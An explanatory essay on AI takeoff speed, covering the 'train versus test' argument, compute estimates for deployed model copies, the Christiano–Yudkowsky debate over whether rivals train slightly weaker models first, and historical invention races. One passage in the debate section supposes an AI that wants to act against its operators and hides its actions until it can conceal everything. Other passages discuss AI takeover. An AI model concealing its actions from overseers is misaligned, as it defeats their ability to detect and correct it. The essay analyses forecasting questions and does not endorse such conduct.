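# Can one AI laboratory train a powerful model before rivals train slightly weaker ones?

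## What is a train-versus-test race, and why does it matter for takeoff speed?

Forecasters disagree about how suddenly very powerful artificial intelligence will arrive. Some expect one project to leap past the rest, while others expect many projects to advance together with only small gaps between them. One argument in this dispute, called "train versus test", starts from the fact that training a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of computation, while using it for any single job takes very little. A laboratory that has just trained a system therefore has enough computers to use it on a vast scale straight away. If the system is very powerful, the world could change abruptly, though how abruptly depends on what systems everyone else is using by then.

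A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. Running a model means using the finished parameters to do work, such as answering a question or writing code.

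The "test" in "train versus test" means running a trained model, not checking it for safety before release. Machine-learning researchers traditionally train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, and "test" came to cover everything a model does after training.

A train-versus-test race is a contest between a laboratory that will soon finish training a powerful model and rivals trying to train something nearly as good before it does. Once the laboratory finishes, it will immediately run many copies of the model. A laboratory's successor is the next model it trains that is clearly more capable than its last. A laboratory's lead is the time a follower would need to reach where the laboratory is now.

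### What counts as a slow takeoff

Takeoff is AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Those definitions don't specify when a takeoff begins or ends. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test that uses economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has had comparable effects.

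Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only in relative terms, and it would be a moderate one in Bostrom's scheme. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never achieved.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for growth faster than slow in Christiano's sense, meaning a doubling with no earlier doubling even a quarter as fast. He found two candidates. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are sparse. If they are roughly right, a fast takeoff would be the first such break in about 5,000 years.

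Economic output is a crude measure of takeoff, however. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls it overrated, and one reason, given in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, is that AI may improve steadily for years while it is still too small a part of the economy to affect the total noticeably. For example, if AI supplies 1 unit of a 100-unit economy and grows fourfold every year while the rest stays constant, total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. Output more than doubles in the fourth year after growing by only 63 percent over the previous three, so the economy fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though AI grew at the same rate every year. For this reason, the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates the speed at which AI's capabilities improve from the speed at which its impact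 on the world grows. The train-versus-test argument bears on both, because a laboratory that suddenly runs many copies of a new model raises the impact of AI even if the model itself is only a modest improvement.

### How one training run becomes a workforce

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists reasons to expect a jump in progress near the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Katja Grace announced the list in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018). Its "Train vs. test" entry distinguishes three uses of computation: searching for a design that works, training a particular system on that design, and running the system.

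AI Impacts expected searching for a good design to take much more computation than training a model, and training to take much more than running one copy. Researchers with enough hardware for the search could therefore train a good design as soon as they found it, then quickly run a vast number of copies. The worry is that the world would go from having no capable AI systems to having very many.

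Training a model takes more chips than running it, by as wide a margin as AI Impacts supposed. *Train once, deploy many*, from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, describes leading models that need tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few dozen to run one instance.

A worked example shows how large the workforce could be. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take a dense model, one that uses all of its parameters on every token, and let it have N parameters. To process a token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations, and generating text requires only this forward pass. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, the backward pass costs about twice as much as the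 forward one. That adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same computers, working for the same length of time, could generate

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens and training took 90 days. The cluster can then generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 0.5 trillion a day. A worker who produces 10 tokens a second for eight hours a day produces 288,000 tokens a day, so the cluster could support about 1.7 million such workers.

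The number of copies a laboratory can run after training grows as it trains on more data. According to *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, if model size and training time are fixed, training on ten times the data requires a cluster ten times as large, which can then run ten times as many copies. If a laboratory spends a hundred times as much to train a model ten times larger on ten times the data, it can again run ten times as many copies, each of them ten times larger.

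Still, 1.7 million is an upper bound, and probably a loose one. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chips can process many tokens in parallel. In generation, each token depends on the one before it, and the chips must fetch the parameters from memory at every step, so they are idle much of the time. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* accordingly ties generation speed to memory bandwidth as well as model size. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that chips running models achieve between 5 and 30 percent of their theoretical speed in practice. If, plausibly, the cluster reached 40 percent in training and 10 percent in generation, the 1.7 million workers would shrink to about 430,000. Long contexts also require memory and operations that the figure of 2N leaves out, because a copy working on a big task must store a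 record of everything it has read and written and use it to generate each new token.

The number of workers a cluster can support also depends on how many tokens make up a day's work, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, perhaps 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which is close to the assumption above. The second is based on GPT-5, the model OpenAI released in August 2025, which needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, and the cluster in the example supports between 62,500 and 625,000 workers, before any allowance for idle chips.

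The number falls further if models reason at length before they answer. If a new model needs a hundred times as many tokens for each job, the same cluster can do a hundredth as many jobs. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a rapid shift toward using more computation per job would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts that laboratories will serve fewer copies of each new model at once.

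Other estimates are higher. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calculated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is nearly a thousand times more than the example's 1.7 million workers for 90 days, or about 0.4 million worker-years. The difference comes mainly from the forecast he relied on, which assumed that a human-level system would need far more computing power to train, relative to what it needs to run. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* questions his scenario on this ground, since the first such systems may be very expensive to run. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on the clusters he expects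 by about 2027.

These numbers differ by factors of a thousand or more, so no single one is reliable. Even the low ones imply that a large organisation would appear within days of a training run ending.

### What the copies replace

AI Impacts did not think that this amounts to a discontinuity, a term its list uses for a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. For example, it counts the 2007 improvement in computer chess as a discontinuity of a little over five years. According to the list's entry on "deployment scaling", easy copying is not enough to produce a discontinuity. Nearly every product takes much less effort to make again than to make the first time, so if easy copying were enough, discontinuities would be everywhere. Software takes almost no effort to copy. A company that writes a new audio player can put it on millions of machines, but nothing dramatic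 happens because each machine already had a slightly worse one.

AI Impacts considers "train vs. test" a more specific version of the same argument and gives it the same answer. The million copies of the new model take over from a million copies of a slightly worse one. For a discontinuity, either the search must find a design that improves on earlier ones by much more than usual, or the first working design must already be far better than every other way of solving the same problems. Copying would amplify that jump but not cause it. AI Impacts held this view cautiously and acknowledged that it might have missed a stronger form of the argument.

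The way laboratories have since used their computers supports the answer. A commercial laboratory runs its previous model while it trains the next one, whereas the worry applies to a cluster that only trains until the new model is finished and then runs a model for the first time. Epoch AI estimated that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, and devoted about 44 percent of it to running models. If OpenAI had stopped all training and experiments and used all its computers to run a new model, its capacity for running models would have risen to about 2.3 times what it was. It was already generating about 19 trillion tokens a day, nearly forty times the output of the cluster in the worked example.

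There is also reason to expect laboratories to use roughly similar amounts of computation for training and running models. Within limits, training a model longer reduces the computation needed to run it at the same quality. A laboratory that uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for running would do better to use 10 for each. Running one copy may take very little computation compared with training, but customers want a great many copies.

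So nearly everything depends on how much better the new copies are than the old ones. *Train once, deploy many* uses a simple model to estimate this. The first assumption is that twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I, the computation spent on running them. The second is that a laboratory can make up for x times less training with x^c times more running, where c is a constant. Together, these assumptions make output proportional to I × T^c, where T is the computation spent on training. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a fleet of chips does twice as much work when its owner replaces the old model with one that had twice the training, and ten times as much with one that had ten times the training.

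The formula holds only over a few factors of ten, and it fails for work that the weaker model cannot do no matter how many copies run. People who expect a fast takeoff have this failure in mind. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that a slightly worse design must have only a slightly smaller effect.

AI Impacts' answer also leaves open who owns the slightly worse copies. If only the leading laboratory has them, the world may see smooth progress while one organisation gets ahead of the rest, perhaps far enough to dominate them. Christiano argues that competition will prevent this, since someone else can train a slightly weaker model first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* illustrates the two possibilities with weapons. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it built nuclear weapons, they had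 nothing similar. Which of these a newly trained model resembles depends on how much worse the best model outside its laboratory is.

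## Will someone always train a slightly weaker model first?

Christiano expects the best model outside the laboratory to be only slightly worse than the laboratory's own. In 2018, when he was a researcher at OpenAI, he based this on a four-step general argument about technology.

1. For most things, it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version than to build the thing itself.
2. The slightly worse version is almost as valuable.
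3. Many people want the thing and are trying to build it.
4. So someone builds the slightly worse version first.

The same argument then applies to the slightly worse version, which must have had a slightly worse predecessor. If the argument holds at every step, a very powerful model comes after a long series of weaker models that have already changed the world a great deal. Christiano expected, for example, that AI that could make the world economy grow by 50 percent a year would arrive some years before AI that could make it grow by 100 percent.

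These four steps establish the order of events but not the time between them. They would all hold even if an AI appeared only two hours before a better one. Christiano's argument about the length of time relies on investors.

### A rival with half the money

Suppose a laboratory can raise $X to train a model that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 to train a model that could merely transform the world, because they would have had six months of enormous profits. He applies the same reasoning to war. If the laboratory's model would let it dominate everyone else, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a fairly large military advantage, and used that to take whatever the laboratory had.

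It is possible to estimate how much worse the earlier model would be. Half the money pays for half the computation. The rival also has older algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and if these discoveries make training three times as efficient every year, then six months of them are worth a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A model's effective compute is the computation that went into training it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The earlier model therefore has less effective compute by a factor of

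2 × √3 ≈ 3.5.

If algorithms improve sixfold each year, the factor is 2 × √6, or about 4.9. If chips also get cheaper, so that a dollar buys a third more computation each year, the two factors rise to about 4.0 and 5.7.

The dispute is over how much a factor of 3.5 matters. In Epoch AI's simple model from the previous section, with c equal to 1, the work a fleet of chips does is proportional to how much training the model it runs has had. The earlier model would therefore do 29 percent as much work as the later one on the same chips. Its owner spent half as much and probably has half as many chips, so the earlier workforce would have about a seventh of the later one's output. That is a large handicap, but a seventh of the output of a workforce that could take over the world is still worth a lot of money. The owner also has six months to earn that money and spend it on a better model.

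The share of tasks the earlier model could do is another measure of how much the factor matters. Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff, estimated how much more effective compute a model needs to perform all cognitive tasks than to perform 20 percent of them. His middle estimate was about 3,000 times more, his aggressive one 10 times and his conservative one 100 million times. If the share of tasks rises evenly with each tenfold increase in effective compute, a model with 3.5 times less than the first model to perform all tasks could perform 88 percent of them on the middle estimate, 95 percent on the conservative one and 57 percent on the aggressive one.

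Even a process that is 88 percent automated might produce far less than a fully automated one if the people doing the rest slow it down. Christiano argues that production won't jump when people leave a process altogether, because by then they will have been improving its output only modestly. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how people stopped using horses for transport, or how computers came to play Go without human help.

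### Gains within a training run

A model can improve greatly within days, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that someone will always train a slightly weaker model first. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. In DeepSeek's tests, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, at the start of the run and more than 70 percent by the end. DeepSeek says the run took a little over eight days.

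But Christiano compares a finished model with the best model anyone had six months before. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that its o1 model solved 74 percent of the same problems, so R1-Zero's eight-day climb ended roughly where OpenAI had been four months earlier. People outside DeepSeek never had to adjust to going from no such model to having one within a week.

OpenAI's result fits the argument less well. GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024, solved only 12 percent of the problems. Within four months, the best published score rose about as much between two models as R1-Zero's did within one run. OpenAI moved well ahead on competition mathematics for a while. The second step of Christiano's argument concerns value, and this lead probably wasn't worth much to customers at the time, since few of them needed contest problems solved. Still, a rival who expected GPT-4o's successor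 to be only slightly better would have been badly wrong about this skill.

### Does slightly worse mean slightly less powerful?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through Christiano's essay point by point in September 2021. The two men then debated it over several days, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky agrees that precursors exist, and gave the example of *Homo erectus* as a slightly worse human that can come before humans evolve. But he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have 95 percent of the impact, or even 10 percent.

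He asked Christiano to name the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and the cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Amazon example is weaker than it sounds, because a shop slightly worse than Amazon has few customers while Amazon exists but might do very well without it. A small market share therefore doesn't show that the second-best version was nearly worthless when it was the best available. In war, by contrast, a slightly weaker army may lose everything to a stronger one, though it too would have been formidable six months earlier.

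Yudkowsky's examples of thresholds are a stronger objection. For example, an AI that wants to act against its operators but can conceal only 95 percent of what it does has reason to do nothing, because the operators would catch it. Once it can conceal everything, it has reason to act. Its behaviour then changes suddenly, even if its skill at concealment has improved gradually.

Yudkowsky took another example from nuclear physics. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.999, fewer than one is left on average after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22 million. Raising the factor by 0.2 percent would therefore take the reactor from no useful output to an enormous amount. He expects something similar when AI becomes good enough to improve AI.

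Christiano replied that the first system past such a threshold would be slow. If some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, he said, then years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have set off the process. A reactor just past its threshold can also grow slowly. With a factor of 1.0001, the 1,000 neutrons grow to only about 2,700 over the same 10,000 generations. Whether a threshold causes a jump therefore depends on how far past it the first successful design lands and how long a generation lasts. Cotra suggested that the main disagreement was over how long the first AI capable of explosive self-improvement would take. Yudkowsky thinks it will take quite a short time, while Christiano thinks it will take a long time and that later systems will take less.

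Yudkowsky's most frequent example was the human brain. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the same brain technology but far less than 10 percent of the effect on the planet. Christiano had already called this the best argument for a fast takeoff, though he thought the analogy weak because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or engineering. Chimpanzees are of little use for science because they were never shaped for it, whereas developers will make every model as useful as they can, including the early ones. Scott Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years before setting up a sales department. Its sales then explode, but few companies that care about profit would make the mistake of waiting so long.

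This reply explains why the jump need not recur, but doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky pointed out that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to an ape's brain opened up dozens of fields at once, from metallurgy to nuclear physics. Such changes are possible, then, and a laboratory might stumble on one. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such simple changes probably existed, and asks whether people would fail to find the equivalent ones in AI. If developers adopt each simple, powerful change as soon as it becomes possible, their models will still be weak at the time, and the first effects will be modest.

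How the brain changed matters here. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size and number of neurons, which would make human intelligence a product of scale. Yudkowsky attributed more of the difference to better algorithms. He noted that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours but have not taken over the world. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. She also asked how quickly evolution should have reached human intelligence if size were all that mattered. Yudkowsky had no calculation to offer, and they did not settle the point.

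The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the nearest thing AI has had to a new kind of brain. Christiano estimated that its main predecessor, with continued small fixes, trailed it by a factor of about three on language. If so, the transformer's advantage was slightly smaller than the six-month gap of 3.5 in the worked example. This supports his view, but his figure was a rough one from memory, and the transformer's advantage may change with scale. Yudkowsky asked whether the two designs converged in larger models and did not get a firm answer.

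Others in the conversation disagreed about how much weight the second step deserves as a general rule. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, could think of no physical mechanism that would make the first version of every technology weak. He said the power of the first bomb of a new type depends on the physics of the bomb, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the history of telescopes and steam engines. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the rule, arguing that if new discoveries in field after field rarely have a large immediate impact, there is probably a reason, even if no one has identified it. He would start from a probability of about 5 percent that AI breaks the pattern and would raise it if someone named a feature of AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb.

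Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument. He wrote that he would be fairly convinced of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to bring a jump. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

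### Would anyone know to build it?

Even if a slightly weaker model would be nearly as valuable, someone has to realise this in advance to invest in it. In Yudkowsky's description of how investment happens, a small team gets an exciting result, and a board then decides to put $100 million into a larger version. The slightly worse system of six months earlier had produced no such result, so nobody had a reason to spend $50 million on scaling it up. If investors lack foresight, the first serious attempt can be far more capable than everything before it.

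He connected this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, an important truth that people could discover but few yet know. He said Christiano's argument requires a world without secrets about how to build powerful AI, where nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial method before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks major inventions often come from places where few people were looking, and he cites the Wright brothers as an example.

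Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo. Programs had long played poorly against professionals at the board game Go, but in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky recalls that professional forecasters had given it a 20 percent chance of winning. He said that billions of dollars were going into better software at the time, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was trying to build such a system.

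Christiano at first thought the jump in Go was fairly small, about five years ahead of the earlier trend, but he raised his estimate to about ten years during the debate. He measured the jump in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Before AlphaGo, Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power AlphaGo Zero used while playing, and something more because a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate its gains.

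By that estimate AlphaGo was a discontinuity, even to Christiano, who expects few of them. He had first measured the progress in stones, Go's handicap unit, and Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked that unit in hindsight because it made the jump look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed amount of Elo, and that his graph of the old trend dated from 2014. He thought the jump happened because hardly anyone had been spending money on Go. He expects a jump of several years when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, but not in a field where many companies are already spending all they can afford.

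Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in much the same way about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to replace other methods of finding those shapes, which the original AlphaFold was not, and that its performance shocked specialists who had already seen the original. Christiano did not know how many people had been working on the problem or what the results were worth, but guessed that their value was small. He said that a success surprises him when the result is worth far more than the cost of the research. Neither man gave a figure for AlphaFold 2, so it is better evidence that scientific performance can jump than that economic value can.

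Explaining every jump by a lack of competition has a problem: the amount of competition depends on how the field is defined. In 1903, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but very few if only powered aeroplanes do. Someone defending the rule can choose the definition after the jump has happened. After a fast takeoff, they could say that many companies had been working on AI, but only one on the kind that mattered.

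To avoid this, Christiano offered forecasts. He expected any important AI product to first appear somewhat before it was a big deal and then become steadily more useful. He guessed that the annual value of Codex, the program-writing model OpenAI had released that summer, would quickly reach some figure below $10 million and then double every year. At that rate, even $10 million would grow to only $160 million after four years. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after its general release. Income from AI coding has therefore been larger, and has risen more abruptly, than Christiano guessed. However, programmers had already been paying for weaker assistants for several years.

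### Would anyone pay for it, and could they build it?

A rival who knows what to build still needs the money to build it. Christiano expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the decisive systems appeared, largely in hope of future profits. With so much money already committed, no single project could easily outspend the rest by a wide margin. His view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. A jump like that would break the assumption that when someone first spends $X, someone else spent half as much six months earlier.

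Investors must also be able to collect their six months of profits, and Yudkowsky doubts that they could. He said that researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but regulators then take years to approve it. He imagined a company whose technology was good enough both to make a true self-driving car and to end the world, and he expected the world to end a few years before the car went on sale. If rules and slow customers delay the revenue from a powerful model, then the weaker model of six months earlier may have been a poor investment, and perhaps nobody trained it.

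Christiano answered that many industries can use AI without waiting for that kind of permission. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and data centres. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to manage its own chips, and that programmers were adopting Codex. Software has since confirmed their view, as programmers took up AI assistants within months of their release and no regulator had to approve the tools. Yudkowsky himself had named coding as one of the less regulated fields where he would look for a sudden rise in income.

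Christiano's argument requires the "someone else" who trains the slightly weaker model to be a different organisation. If only one laboratory can build models of this kind, it may well have trained the weaker but useful model itself. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was in roughly that position with AlphaFold 2, because many of the ingredients were available to everyone but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He also mentioned that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had a lead even though its rivals had billions to invest.

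In a similar exchange about Nvidia, Christiano said he believed the company was selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make, because no one had yet found it worthwhile to challenge its lead. He predicted that the markup would shrink as AI grew and competitors such as Google caught up. Five years later, Nvidia has competitors but still dominates the market and charges far more than its chips cost to make, which shows that large profits can attract rivals for years without those rivals catching up.

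A rival capable of training a slightly weaker model might also choose not to use it. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano assumed every laboratory could control the most powerful model it could train. If nobody knows how to do that, a sensible owner of the weaker model will not use it to seize territory or remake the economy, because the attempt might end in catastrophe. The less cautious laboratory that trains the next model would then face no rival that had gained an advantage by using the weaker model.

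In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question on which they clearly disagreed. Christiano initially gave AI less than a 4 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, so Yudkowsky had better predicted how soon AI would reach that level. But DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold the year before, and the two laboratories announced their results within three days of each other.

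## How closely did rivals follow one another in earlier technologies?

Near-ties like the one at the Mathematical Olympiad are common in the history of science and technology. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, found 261 cases in 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). If other people nearly always make the same invention independently at about the same time, then Christiano's appeal to the historical record is sound, and a laboratory with a powerful new model should expect a rival close behind.

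### Lists of simultaneous inventions

Merton argued that every scientific discovery is in principle a "multiple", his word for a discovery that several people make independently. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his view that the discoveries that need explaining are those only one person ever makes. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who died in 1810 and left many results unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

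Cavendish also shows that such lists can include discoveries made far apart in time. By 1781 he had found the relation between voltage and current now known as Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published 46 years later. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases were closer together than that, but Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* puts most of them only within the same decade. An invention with a gap of nine years could therefore still appear on the list. A company nine years behind the language models of 2026 would hardly count as a competitor, since Google's researchers had only just published the transformer in 2017.

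A list of multiples can't show how often inventors have rivals, either. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery with picking apples. A thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples are chosen by no one, 368 by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 19 by four or more. Price pointed out that the proportions of doubles and triples are close to those in Merton's collection. But in this model, 58 percent of the chosen apples are chosen by only one person. Most discoveries could therefore have a single discoverer even with hundreds of multiples on record.

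The model assumes that discoverers are interchangeable. According to Kelly (2010), the psychologist Dean Simonton found roughly this when he reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue. The result also depends heavily on how many people are reaching. With three thousand people and the same thousand apples, at least two people reach for 84 percent of the apples that anyone reaches for. This fits Clancy's conclusion in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big and less common for the rest. Merton (1963) warned in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He wrote that if funders cut the number of teams to one or two, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

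In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a shared database, usually before they publish. Hill and Stein used the deposit dates to identify teams that had finished the same structure independently, so they could track the losers as well as the winners. The teams that came second were 2.5 percent less likely to publish and 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received about 20 percent fewer citations. They still kept most of the reward. A company that comes second in a race for customers may keep less, and an army may lose everything.

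In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, a patent law paper, Lemley (2011) argues that two or more teams invented almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. In his account, inventors respond to the same demand, draw on the same published knowledge and work within the same laws of physics. When a component such as a battery suddenly becomes cheaper or better, everyone waiting for it can start at once. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other, and Noyce was sure that somebody else would soon have done it if his company hadn't.

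Lemley found few exceptions, and most of those were accidents, such as the mould that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin. The exception he takes most seriously is the photocopier. Large companies were looking for ways to copy documents with light-sensitive chemicals when Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, tried static electricity instead. Nobody else developed a similar technology for decades, even though plenty of companies wanted a better way to copy documents and had the money to look for one.

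In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson said that Lemley got his facts wrong about Thomas Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained of personal attacks and said their argument had oddities of its own. A pair of dates is the most useful evidence of how far ahead an inventor was.

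### Seven races

The table gives dates for seven races, including some that people often cite as near-ties and some in which one side had a long lead. These are famous cases, so they don't show how closely rivals followed one another for the average invention.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag | How the follower got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell's patent application, 14 February 1876 | Elisha Gray's notice to the patent office, 14 February 1876 | Same day | Independent work, also building on the telegraph |
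| Aeroplane flight of about 40 minutes | Wright brothers, 5 October 1905 | Henri Farman, autumn 1908 | 3 years | French designs, with some knowledge of the Wrights' gliders |
| Jet aircraft | Germany, 27 August 1939, with Hans von Ohain's engine | Britain, 15 May 1941, with Frank Whittle's engine | 21 months | Independent work that Whittle had begun by 1930 |
| Fission bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months | Its own uranium and plutonium industry, helped by espionage |
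| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 or 22 November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years | Mostly its own research |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months | A rocket programme already under way |
| Covid-19 mRNA vaccine, US authorisation | Pfizer-BioNTech, 11 December 2020 | Moderna, 18 December 2020 | 7 days | Parallel work from the same published genome |

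Several of these lags depend on the choice of milestone. Bell filed his patent before he first got a telephone to work, in March 1876. Whittle and von Ohain both ran engines on test stands in 1937, so measuring by test runs gives a gap of less than a year instead of the 21 months between the first flights.

The American lead in hydrogen bombs is especially hard to measure because it depends on which devices count. The American device of 1952 was the size of a building, too big for any aeroplane to carry. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was small enough to drop from an aircraft, which put the United States briefly behind in deliverable weapons, but it got most of its energy from fission and was far less powerful. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb, which can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, in November 1955. The United States was therefore nine months ahead if the 1953 bomb counts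 as a hydrogen bomb, and three years ahead if it doesn't.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar table of strategically significant races, listing the years in which countries acquired the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with multiple warheads that can hit separate targets. The second country followed the first by four years for the fission bomb and about five for multiple-warhead missiles, but by about a year or less for the hydrogen bomb, satellites and human spaceflight. Later followers took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 years after and China 19.

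All of Bostrom's races come from the Cold War, when two superpowers each wanted whatever the other had and spent heavily to get it. His table is therefore useful for thinking about determined rivals, but it leaves out technologies in which only one side succeeded. The United States had stealth attack aircraft in service by 1983. China's first stealth fighter entered service 34 years later, in 2017. Adding stealth aircraft to the table would change the impression it gives.

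### Half a fission bomb

The fission bomb had the longest lag in the table of seven races, and Christiano considers it the biggest exception to his argument. A slightly worse version was hard to build because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, the amount of uranium or plutonium at which each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, in two parts that a gun drove together. With half as much uranium, the same design would have produced a weak explosion at best.

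The threshold made the first nuclear weapons far more powerful than earlier explosives. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the best explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace lists other features of the bomb that may have contributed to the jump. It used a new physical phenomenon, it cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and people understood that it was possible only when it was already worth building on a huge scale. Physicists had discovered fission in December 1938, so nobody had time to make a profitable small attempt before the large one.

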